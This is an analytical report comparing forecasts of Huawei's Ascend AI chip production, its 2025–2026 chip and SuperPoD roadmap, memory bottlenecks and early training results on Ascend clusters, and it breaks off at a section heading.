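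The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure for 2025, saying in June of that year that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips. In September, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, converts other people's estimates, five for 2025 and two for 2026, into equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. According to Epoch AI, The Wall Street Journal has since reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

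| Forecaster | Published | Unit of count | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | chips | not explained | runs the export controls |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | units | adds up dies, memory and yields | sell market data and want tighter controls |
| Bloomberg's sources in Gulf News | September 2025 | dies and units | Huawei's internal plan | Huawei wants customers to expect supply |
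| Adamson and colleagues | October 2025 | B300-equivalents | converts other estimates | oppose selling Nvidia's B30A to China |
| CFR | December 2025 | units | assumes growth from a 2025 base | opposes selling Nvidia's H200 to China |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | units, all Chinese vendors | market research | sells the full report |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | units | Huawei's expectation | as for Bloomberg's sources |
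| Epoch AI | mid-2026 | units and H100-equivalents | models each source of memory | none obvious |

Most of the forecasters who show their calculations want the United States to keep or tighten its export controls. A low estimate of Huawei's output supports their case, because it suggests that the controls work and that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in China.

The table also has fewer independent estimates than rows. Epoch AI takes the size of the memory stockpile and CXMT's planned wafer starts from SemiAnalysis. Adamson and colleagues use SemiAnalysis for Chinese HBM and for one of their two 2026 estimates. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about Chinese memory, several of these forecasts are also wrong.

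Banks seem to have published more about market share than about output. Adamson and colleagues use five sources for 2025, including the broker Bernstein, which they cite as estimating that all other Chinese designers together made half as much as Huawei. Bernstein also expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, Tom's Hardware reports. But market shares can change because Nvidia sells less, even if Ascend output stays the same.

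### The totals in common units

The table below covers only Huawei and gives output in thousands of units, then in thousands of H100-equivalents. A 910B counts as 0.38 H100-equivalents, a 910C as 0.76 and a 950 as 0.51. One B300-equivalent is about 3.8 H100-equivalents. A question mark means the figure depends on a guess about which chips Huawei makes.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
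| US Commerce Department | 200 / 150? | | | |
| Patel and colleagues, no foreign HBM in 2026 | 805 / 550 | 250–300 / 190–230 | | |
| Bloomberg's sources in Gulf News | 700? / 380? | 700 / 510–610? | | |
| Adamson and colleagues | range of 150–550 | range of 240–610 | | |
| CFR, median case | 400 / 300 | 1,000 / 635 | 2,000 / 1,020 | |
| CFR, high case | 800 / 610 | 2,000 / 1,270 | 4,000 / 2,040 | |
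| DIGITIMES | | over 1,060 / 620? | | |
| Wall Street Journal | | 1,500 / 880? | | |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 800 / 550? | 1,500 / 880 | | |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | | 240 / 120 | 670–1,350? / 340–680? | just under 1,000 / just under 1,000 |

SemiAnalysis also counted 507,000 units for 2024. Most were 910Bs, which puts the total somewhere between 190,000 and 290,000 H100-equivalents.

The guesses about chip models matter more than some of the others. The Commerce Department did not say which chips it meant, and 200,000 910Bs would count for only half as much as 200,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources expected up to a million dies in 2025. About 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of them, and the table assumes that the rest went into 910Bs.

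Huawei's plan for 2026 included 100,000 units of a new four-die chip. If the dies were of the 910 type, each chip would be worth about 1.5 H100-equivalents. But Gulf News also links this chip to the 950DT, which Huawei eventually gave two smaller dies and about a third of the speed of four 910-type dies.

DIGITIMES forecast that all Chinese vendors together would produce 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025, with Huawei accounting for more than half. That growth rate implies only 900,000 in 2025, far below the 1.65 million that IDC counted, so DIGITIMES probably leaves out many of the weaker chips. For both DIGITIMES and the Wall Street Journal, the table uses the average speed per chip from Epoch AI's mix.

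Epoch AI's 2026 total includes foreign memory and the 950PR, but its figures for later years include neither, so the last two rows are not a forecast that output will fall in 2027. The 2027 range also depends on further assumptions about CXMT's yield and which version of the 950DT Huawei sells. If Huawei kept making 750,000 950PRs a year, the total would be roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028. That 2027 total is close to CFR's median case, though CFR simply assumed that output would double.

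### What the 1.5 million Ascends are

Epoch AI built its total for 2026 by asking which memory Huawei could get and which chip each kind of memory fits.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-like, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled Korean HBM, stretched by 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
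| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

(The total implies about 0.79 H100-equivalents for a 910C, slightly more than the 0.76 used for the other forecasts.)

Chips with Chinese HBM supply about 14% of this computing power, the 950PR supplies 43%, and chips with foreign memory supply the rest. Huawei's total computing power rises by more than half from 2025 to 2026, but the computing power of its chips with HBM falls slightly, from about 550,000 H100-equivalents to 500,000.

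The largest item in Epoch AI's model is based on Huawei's shipping plan, with no discount for delays. Two insiders said in March that Huawei intended to ship around 750,000 950PRs during the year, RTHK (2026) reported. They expected mass production to begin in April and full shipments in the second half.

That also weakens the apparent confirmation from the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI notes that its median is close to the newspaper's 1.5 million, but the newspaper reported what Huawei expected to ship, and half of Epoch AI's total is what Huawei planned to ship. The agreement supports Epoch AI's estimate of the other 750,000 chips, but is little evidence of whether Huawei will deliver the 950PRs.

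The 950DT figure looks like the weakest part of the total because CXMT started making HBM3E so late. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM came out before January, the total would be 1.26 million units and 760,000 H100-equivalents.

Revenue is only a weak check on these forecasts because Huawei keeps some Ascends for its own cloud business. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 for each of 1.5 million Ascends. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 320,000 950DTs alone would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Huawei may therefore have expected to sell fewer 950DTs in 2026 than Epoch AI estimates it will make.

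### Huawei's output next to Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip is also more than six times as fast, so Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its total reaches 6% of Nvidia's.

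Nvidia's output is also an estimate. In October 2025, Adamson and colleagues forecast that Nvidia would make only 4.34 million B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 16.5 million H100-equivalents. They started from Nvidia's 2025 revenue and average prices, then assumed that the worldwide stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be about 5% of their figure for Nvidia. They also estimated Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging at 63%, and used that share to estimate the output of all American-designed AI chips at 26 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be about 3% of that total.

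Nvidia's lead is much larger if Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI puts it at nearly 200 to 1 in arithmetic throughput in 2026, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much throughput per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands. But it also expects Nvidia's chips to improve faster than Huawei's, raising the advantage per gigabyte to nine times, so the overall lead only halves to about 100 to 1. Measured by memory bandwidth, the 2028 lead would be 32 to 1.

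CFR finds the same pattern with cruder assumptions. Even in its high case, where Huawei's chip output grows fivefold in two years, Huawei goes from producing about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 to 2% in 2027. CFR calculates that if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

A Chinese training run needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many Nvidia sells elsewhere, so the ratio of Chinese output to Nvidia's does not directly limit the size of the run. The ratio does affect whether Chinese developers can keep up with American ones, and the forecasts disagree much less about that than about how many chips China will make.

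### Why the totals differ

Bloomberg's forecast is 1.6 million dies and the Wall Street Journal's is 1.5 million units, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Bloomberg's sources were describing 700,000 finished chips: 600,000 910Cs, which use 1.2 million dies, and 100,000 four-die chips, which use 400,000. Epoch AI's 1.5 million units contain about three million dies, almost twice Bloomberg's total.

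The forecasts also treat inventory differently. Bloomberg's sources included dies Huawei already had in stock, so their figure covers what Huawei could assemble, regardless of who made the parts or when. SemiAnalysis counts dies from both TSMC and SMIC. The Commerce Department may have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, which would make its figure of 200,000 easier to defend. In October 2025, Adamson and colleagues still thought it possible that China had not made any Ascends in volume, because every known teardown had found a TSMC die.

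The treatment of memory makes the largest difference to the forecasts. Patel and colleagues' total for 2026 could have been about 18 times as high, with the same estimate of SMIC's die output, if they had expected ample high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CFR did not model memory.

Unlike the others, CFR's high case was meant to show that Huawei would stay far behind Nvidia even if it made implausibly many chips, so its figure of four million for 2027 is not a prediction. Chris McGuire, who wrote the analysis, described his 2025 figure of 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire attributed 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, and seems to have confused this with its forecast for 2026.

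### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

IDC counted 812,000 Huawei accelerators for 2025. SemiAnalysis's forecast was within 1% of that, though it was published in September, when most of the year was over. In May, TechNode reported a figure of 700,000, which was also fairly close. The Commerce Department's figure was too low by a factor of four, unless it counted only chips with Chinese-made dies.

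McGuire, who spent a decade in government, including the first months of the second Trump administration, had defended the department's figure of 200,000. He argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that officials probably had good reason for publishing it. He also cited Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs for 2025 as support because the two were roughly similar. His comparison left out up to 400,000 other dies in the same Bloomberg report, which Huawei could use to make 910Bs.

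The best evidence for 2026 is IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half. That is about twice what Patel and colleagues expected for the whole year without foreign memory, and more than 80% of the 700,000 in the plan that Bloomberg reported. If Huawei shipped as many in the second half, the year's total would be 1.14 million, a little above CFR's median case.

Patel and colleagues stated that their forecast assumed no smuggling. Their estimate of Chinese HBM has held up well and was, if anything, too high. They were wrong about the other sources of memory. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei still had enough then for several hundred thousand chips. They also dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei later planned half of its 2026 output around a similar memory.

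The second and larger mistake by Patel and colleagues was to leave chips like the 950PR out of the total because they considered such chips poor at reinforcement learning. They may still turn out to be right about that, but the chips count toward output whatever they are good for. Epoch AI's total is about 1.2 million units above the SemiAnalysis forecast. The 950PR accounts for 750,000 of these units, and foreign memory accounts for nearly all the rest.

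IDC's count does not fit Epoch AI's breakdown perfectly either. If full shipments of the 950PR began only in the second half, most of the 572,000 chips should be from the 910 series. Yet Epoch AI's breakdown includes only 430,000 910Cs for the entire year. Huawei may have delivered chips that it finished in 2025, or it may have had more Korean memory left than Epoch AI thinks. The 950PR could also have shipped early. Epoch AI puts its mass production in the first quarter, while insiders cited by RTHK said April.

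To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half, 60% more than in the first. That is possible if the 950PR ramp went to plan. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up, but this does not include a number. No forecaster seems to have published a new total since then. A range of 1.1 to 1.5 million units, or roughly 650,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, seems reasonable for 2026.

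### The case that forecasters underestimate Huawei

Adamson and colleagues argue that Huawei cannot make enough chips for China whether or not Nvidia sells there, and that Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei by restricting Nvidia. They are answering the argument that Nvidia's sales in China would take customers from Huawei and slow its development. Another version of that argument follows from a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in autumn 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. If he is right, export controls would do little except give Huawei the Chinese market.

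Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, and McGuire both call Huang's statement false and note that Nvidia wants to sell to China. McGuire adds that US policy gave chip companies a reason to exaggerate, because once Washington was willing to allow sales of chips slightly better than China's best, companies could get permission to sell better chips by overstating how good Huawei's were. This is a good reason to discount Huang's claim, but McGuire helped analyse Chinese chipmaking for the governments that imposed the controls, so he too has a position to defend. Huang's statement also includes no production figure to check.

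*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since SK hynix shipped HBM3E in volume in 2024 and CXMT was shipping an equivalent in 2026, with HBM4 planned for 2027. The dates are roughly right, but a generation gap is a poor guide to production volume, and CXMT was still making very little HBM3E.

The forecasters' own record is a better argument than either. The Commerce Department's figure for 2025, SemiAnalysis's forecast and the Bloomberg plan for 2026 were all too low, while CFR's supposedly extreme figure for 2025 was about right. Since several forecasts have been too low, it makes sense to expect the next one to be low too.

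How much to adjust the forecasts depends on which chips are counted. Most of the unexpected output in 2026 relied on foreign HBM, which is running out, or came from a chip that needs no HBM. Only production of the chip without HBM can grow much by 2028. CFR's high case for 2027 is four million 950s. If they were all 950DTs, they would need about 20 million HBM stacks, more than three times what CXMT would make that year at a 25% yield. If they were all 950PRs, they would need no HBM, and about 17,000 SMIC wafers a month would cover the compute dies. Huawei could therefore plausibly beat the forecasts for total units by a wide margin again without making many more of the chips it recommends for training.

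## Huawei's chip roadmap: what was announced in 2025 and changed in 2026

The training capacity of a given number of Ascends also depends on their generation, because Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips about once a year. In September 2025 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave dates and specifications for the next four chips. In September 2026 David Wang, another rotating chairman, brought the third chip forward by up to nine months. The change matters much less for total training compute than it sounds, because the faster chip needs proportionally more memory.

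### The 2025 roadmap

| Chip | Planned date | Peak, FP8 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter of 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | fourth quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | fourth quarter of 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | not given | 12 to 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

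Interconnect is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, counting both directions. Xu said the 960 would have twice the 950's computing power, memory, memory bandwidth and number of interconnect ports. But his total interconnect figure for a system of 15,488 chips works out at only 2.2 TB/s per chip, so the 960 would have twice the computing power with hardly any more capacity to exchange data. For the 970, Xu promised at least 1.5 times the 960's memory bandwidth, which would be 12 TB/s, whereas Epoch AI gives 14.4 TB/s.

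### The September 2026 revision

In slides presented in April, Huawei (2026) still scheduled the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. In September, Wang announced that Huawei would split it into two variants, as it had done with the 950. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, three months earlier, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). Wang also confirmed the 970 for 2028, but no longer named a quarter, and added a 980 for 2029.

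The 960DT's speed is unchanged from 2025, at 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in the 4-bit format FP4 (李 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). The revised roadmap therefore narrows the gap to Nvidia for part of 2027. Before the revision, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's that year, but it seems to have assumed that Huawei would still be selling the 950. Nvidia's chip would be roughly nine times as fast as a 960DT.

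However, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Wang said the 960DT would be "ready" (就绪) in the first quarter, which could mean anything from a finished design to chips delivered to customers. Training on thousands of 960DTs also requires a complete system. Amprazis (2026), in *Η Huawei παρουσίασε το Atlas 960E, ένα AI SuperPoD*, dates the first such system to the third quarter of 2027, only three months before Xu's original date for the 960 and its system.

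Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, but insiders expected full shipments only in the second half of the year. If the 960DT follows the same pattern, most of Huawei's 2027 output of that chip will come late in the year.

### Did the 950DT ship on time?

The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, so as of early December Huawei is not yet late. It has probably delivered some of the chips, but there is little sign that it is shipping them in volume.

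Wang said in September that SuperPoDs with Ascend 950 chips were already in commercial use, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports. (A SuperPoD, or supernode, is a group of chips joined by Huawei's fastest network.) Wang did not say which variant he meant, but it was more likely the 950PR, which had been in production for months and which Xu had said Huawei would sell in SuperPoD servers. Xu had also said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would use the 950DT, so Wang may instead have meant that the 950DT had come early.

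The HBM that Huawei was shipping in November points to the 950DT, though Huawei also calls the 950PR's memory HBM. The 950DT also has a market price, but brokers did not expect volume supply until around the turn of the year. This is all consistent with the chip launching on schedule and most deliveries coming in 2027.

If so, the 950DT will reach volume production at about the time Huawei declares the chip's successor ready. Huawei may keep making both for a while, as it did with the 910B and 910C.

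### Doubling speed without a better process

SMIC's move from N+3 to N+4, probably with the 970, contributes very little to these gains. Most of the fourfold increase in peak arithmetic from the 950 to the 970 has to come from more silicon, in larger dies or more dies per package. Huawei credits Tau scaling, its name for cutting the time a system spends moving and processing data, and better design may well help.

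The 950 has two compute dies of roughly 400 mm² each. A 960 with twice the silicon would have about 1,600 mm², which is not unrealistic because it is only a fifth more than the 910C's two dies combined. Huawei could use two dies of 800 mm², close to the limit of about 850 mm² for a single die, or four dies the size of the 950's.

| Design of a 960 | Yield per die | Good dies per wafer | Chips per wafer |
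|---|---|---|---|
| Two 800 mm² dies | 12% | 8 | 4 |
| Four 400 mm² dies | 35% | 50 | 12 to 13 |

The table uses the higher of the two defect densities assumed earlier for SMIC. At the lower density, four small dies still give almost twice as many chips per wafer as two large ones, so Huawei has a strong reason to add dies instead of enlarging them. By the same reasoning, the 970 would need about 2,600 mm² even on N+4, or six to seven dies of the 950's size.

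Putting more dies in each package shifts risk from SMIC to the packaging firms. Even if every die works before assembly, a bad connection to any one die or memory stack can ruin the whole package. If the 960 had twice as many dies and memory stacks as the 950DT, and each connection was equally likely to fail, a packaging yield of 80% would fall to 64%. Each failure would also destroy twice as much memory.

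That is probably too pessimistic. The 910C already combines two compute dies with eight memory stacks, and CSIS's sources put its packaging yield at about 75%. A package with four dies and eight stacks has only two more parts, which suggests a yield of about 70%. Assembly is also one of the stronger parts of the Chinese chip industry. Still, at a yield of 70% instead of 80%, Huawei would make an eighth fewer chips from the same memory, and each failed package would cost more than a failed 910C.

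In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack compute dies, an approach it calls LogicFolding. The manufacturer splits a circuit across two layers and joins them with hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on one die directly to those on the other. This fits more transistors in the same footprint and lets some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die. Huawei reports that its first phone processor built this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of footprint and uses 41% less power.

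An Ascend die is much harder to stack than a phone processor because it is several times larger and gives off hundreds of watts rather than perhaps ten. Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-layer stacks would have two good dies if each were the size of a phone processor, but only about 1% would if each were 800 mm². In Epoch's version of Huawei's roadmap, the first Ascend to use LogicFolding is the 990 in 2030, so the technique does not affect supply through 2028.

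### SuperPoDs and SuperClusters

Huawei cannot match Nvidia chip for chip, so it tries to compensate by linking more chips together. A SuperCluster consists of many SuperPoDs joined by another network.

| System | Announced | Chips | Peak, FP8 | Memory | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 2025 | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | 1,152 TB | fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 2025 | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | 4,460 TB | fourth quarter of 2027 |
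| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 2026 | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | about 1,000 TB | third quarter of 2027 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 2025 | over 520,000 | 524 EFLOPS | not given | fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | 2025 | over 1 million | 2,000 EFLOPS | not given | fourth quarter of 2027 |
| SuperCluster of 960Es | 2026 | 512,000, or up to 1 million | about 1,000 to 2,000 EFLOPS | not given | not given |

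(An EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The chip counts are maximums, and the speed in the last row is the number of chips multiplied by 2 PFLOPS.)

The systems Huawei has delivered in quantity are much smaller. 财经网 reports that customers had installed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with 910C chips by September 2026, up from 300 a year earlier. Each holds up to 384 chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) adds that the roughly 1,000 systems shipped went to more than 370 customers. The average customer therefore has fewer than three systems, or at most about 1,000 chips, although a few large buyers presumably have far more.

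### Does the 4,096-chip system replace the larger one?

The 960E will probably replace the 15,488-chip design, at least at first. The press release introducing the 960E (Huawei, 2026) neither mentions nor withdraws the larger design, and the "E" leaves room for a larger model later. But the 960E is the only 960 SuperPoD for which Huawei gave a date in 2026, so it is the safer basis for planning.

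Huawei may also have reduced the size of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950. It was still offering that size in March, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*, and Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, reported that the system would have its first public showing in July. In September, the state news agency Xinhua wrote that the 960E raised the maximum from 1,024 chips in the previous generation to 4,096. By that account, the new system is four times the size of its predecessor, rather than half the size as it would be if the Atlas 950 had 8,192 chips. Xinhua's figure of 1,024 could be the size that Huawei sells in practice, since the 8,192-chip design consists of eight groups of 1,024.

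A shortage of HBM probably doesn't explain why Huawei made the system smaller. A 15,488-chip SuperPoD would need nearly four times as much HBM as a 960E, but a customer who wants 15,488 chips needs the same amount of memory whether they come in one SuperPoD or in four. The shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make, but it doesn't determine how many of them Huawei joins with its fastest network. Huawei also still advertises clusters of up to a million chips, which would be odd if it had shrunk the SuperPoD to save memory.

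Memory could matter indirectly, because fewer customers can get 15,488 chips at once when chips are scarce, but engineering seems a better explanation for the smaller SuperPoD. Copper cables can link two cabinets at most, so a large SuperPoD needs optical links, and each optical module is another part that can fail. Huawei says that 4,096 chips would ordinarily need 48,000 modules. At that rate, 15,488 chips would need about 180,000. The 960E instead uses 5,500 near-packaged optics units, a new design that turns the electrical signal into light within a few centimetres of the chip. According to Huawei, this saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. It would be reasonable to try this technology on 4,096 chips before attempting nearly four times as many.

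The 960E also matches the speed of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with half as many chips, so a customer who only wanted 8 EFLOPS in one system is no worse off.

For training, the size of the SuperPoD affects utilisation more than it limits the run, because a developer can spread a run over many SuperPoDs. The estimates of the benefit come from Huawei, which sells the systems. 财经网 reports that in Huawei's simulations, 100,000 chips in SuperPoDs of about 4,000 reach 2.75 times the utilisation of the same number in eight-chip servers. 李 reports a smaller claim from the same event, an increase from 20% to 35%.

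### Why 8,192 linked chips do not have equal access to each other

Xu describes a SuperPoD as a single machine. In one sense it is, because any chip can address memory anywhere in the system. But access speed depends on the distance between the chip and the memory.

Nvidia's current 72-chip rack has a non-blocking network, meaning that all 72 chips can send data at their full 0.9 TB/s at the same time, whichever chips they send it to. Huawei's 384-chip 910C system also has one, at 0.4 TB/s per chip. For 8,192 chips, Huawei uses a hierarchy instead, because a non-blocking network of that size would need too many switches and cables. Epoch AI describes three levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups joined by another layer of switches. Chips in the same rack have short, fast connections, but chips in different groups have to send their data through several shared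 links, any of which may be congested.

The advertised 2 TB/s counts both directions, so a 950DT can send 1 TB/s. That is how fast the chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach other chips more slowly. If every chip sent equal amounts of data to all the others, less than 1% of the traffic would stay within a rack, and seven eighths would have to cross the top layer of switches. The usual measure of whether a network can carry such a load is bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half, but Huawei does not publish this figure.

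How much this matters depends on the software. Engineers can divide a model so that the chips that exchange the most data sit in the same rack and only lighter traffic leaves it. Large SuperPoDs suit mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts"). Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip fewer to store and run. The messages between chips are small, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of any one link. But if engineers place the work badly, chips wait for data and the system runs far below its peak speed.

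Xu already expected training speed to rise less than peak speed. He projected that the 15,488-chip system would have 3.75 times the peak speed of the 8,192-chip one but train 3.2 times as fast, at 15.9 million tokens per second compared with 4.91 million.

Nvidia has the same problem beyond the rack, where each chip's bandwidth falls to about a ninth. But its chips are so much faster that one rack can hold more of the work. Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with Nvidia's next rack and claimed 56.8 times as many processors but only 6.7 times the computing power. By his figures, an Ascend 950DT has less than an eighth of the speed of one Nvidia processor. (Nvidia was counting dies at the time, and there are two in each package, so the gap between finished chips would be about 17 to 1.)

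### A roadmap is not a volume plan

Xu and Wang said when each chip would be available and how many a customer could link together. Neither said how many chips Huawei would make, and the largest systems on the roadmap would probably require more than Huawei can supply.

One complete Atlas 950 SuperCluster needs 524,288 950DTs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 320,000, including those with smuggled memory, and that already looks too high. A SuperCluster of 512,000 960DTs would hold 147 million GB of HBM, and building it would take about 184 million GB because some memory is lost in packaging at an 80% yield. On the earlier assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would get roughly 120 to 160 million GB in all of 2027, which is not enough for one such cluster. A million-chip cluster would take more than the entire supply for 2028.

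These sizes are better understood as limits of the network design, but they suggest that the network will not be what stops Huawei from building a cluster of several hundred thousand chips.

Huawei's problem is production. According to Peddie, the company said in September that supply fell short of demand. An earlier launch date will not ease that shortage unless the new chip makes better use of the scarce parts.

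### Compute per gigabyte

The 960 has the same ratio of compute to memory as the 144 GB version of the 950DT. That version performs 1 PFLOPS, or 6.9 TFLOP/s per gigabyte, and the 960 doubles both its speed and its memory. When HBM limits production, switching to the 960 therefore doesn't increase the total compute Huawei can produce, because each 960 uses as much memory as two 950DTs.

The 960 compares worse if Huawei would otherwise have made the 96 GB version of the 950DT. The next table shows what 100 million GB of HBM could support before packaging losses.

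| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, smaller version | 96 GB | 1.04 million | 530,000 |
| 950DT, larger version | 144 GB | 690,000 | 350,000 |
| 960 | 288 GB | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 970, if it also has 288 GB | 288 GB | 350,000 | 700,000 |

Switching from 96 GB 950DTs to 288 GB 960s would cut total compute by a third. The high end of the earlier 2027 estimate of 340,000 to 680,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM assumed that Huawei would sell only the 96 GB chip. If all the memory went into 960s instead, the high end would be about 450,000, and the central figure of half a million would be too high. The actual effect should be smaller, since 960DTs will probably arrive in volume only late in the year.

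Huawei could avoid the loss by selling a 960 with less memory. At 192 GB, it would have the same ratio as the 96 GB 950DT. The 960E's stated capacity of 1 PB, or about 244 GB per chip, could reflect such a cut, but Huawei may simply have rounded down from 1.18 PB. Nvidia is reportedly considering a similar cut for one of its next chips because memory is expensive. With less memory per chip, though, a large model has to be spread over more chips, which adds to the communication between them.

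An earlier 960 also wouldn't help much if compute dies were the scarce part, because it needs about twice the silicon of a 950. Its advantages are that a developer needs half as many chips for the same peak speed, and a model fits on fewer of them. Both could raise utilisation, though the slow growth in interconnect speed works against this.

The 970 is the first chip on the roadmap that could increase compute per gigabyte of HBM. Xu planned to double its speed again but did not commit to a specific memory capacity. At best, the 970 will stay at 288 GB and offer twice as much compute per gigabyte as the 960. But Xu also said that memory capacity would grow with each generation, and 财经网 reports that it will rise substantially on the 970 and 980. If the 970 had 50% more memory than the 960, compute per gigabyte would rise by only a third. In any case, the 970 goes on sale in the fourth quarter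 of 2028, so it can add little to that year's supply.

The 960PR may matter more for total output. It could be the successor with cheap memory that Huawei's earlier plans lacked. If it needs no HBM and is twice as fast as the 950PR, 750,000 of them would provide about 760,000 H100-equivalents, more computing power than all the chips that Chinese HBM is likely to support in 2027. Making them would take roughly 6,200 SMIC wafers a month at a 35% yield. But Huawei does not expect the 960PR before the third quarter of 2027, so production on that scale would fall mostly in 2028. The chip would also presumably share the 950PR's weakness in reinforcement learning.

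## Training large models on Ascend: the record so far

Huawei's own papers report 52% utilisation for a conventional model and 30% for a sparse one, the kind most leading developers now train. By the usual measure of a run's size, the 30% is closer to 15%. Outside Huawei, DeepSeek tried to train on Ascend but reportedly gave up. China Telecom has trained several large models on up to 8,192 Ascend chips.

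### Pangu Ultra: a dense model on 8,192 chips

*Pangu Ultra* (April 2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster had 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, which is consistent with the 910B. At the reported utilisation of 52%, the run would have lasted about 77 days without interruptions.

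Much of the work went into reducing waiting time. The model is too big for one chip, so the team divided its 94 layers into eight stages on different chips and passed small batches through them, as on a production line. The last stage has nothing to do at the start of each step, and the first has nothing to do in the middle. With *p* stages and *n* small batches, the idle share is:

*idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)*

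The team trained 128 copies of the model in parallel on batches of up to 2,048 sequences, which gives each copy 16 small batches and an idle share of about 30%. Giving each chip six thin slices of the model instead of one thick slice cut this to 6.8%, and utilisation reached 43%. The team got from 43% to 52% mainly by merging operations, so that data made fewer trips to memory, and by sending results between chips while they were still calculating. (The paper calls this a 9% relative improvement, but it is nine percentage points, or about a fifth more speed.)

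Bigger clusters are harder to keep busy because developers can only increase the batch so far before the extra data stops helping the model learn. If the team had doubled the number of chips and kept the same batch, each copy of the model would have had only eight small batches, and by the same formula the idle share would have risen from 6.8% to about 13%.

Deep models are prone to loss spikes, sudden jumps in prediction error that can do lasting damage. The team rescaled the signals inside each layer and started from smaller random weights, and saw no spikes in the whole run. This is good evidence that the arithmetic was stable, but it doesn't show that the chips were reliable, because when a chip fails, the developer reloads a saved copy of the model and the error curve continues as before.

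### Pangu Ultra MoE: a sparse model on 6,000 chips

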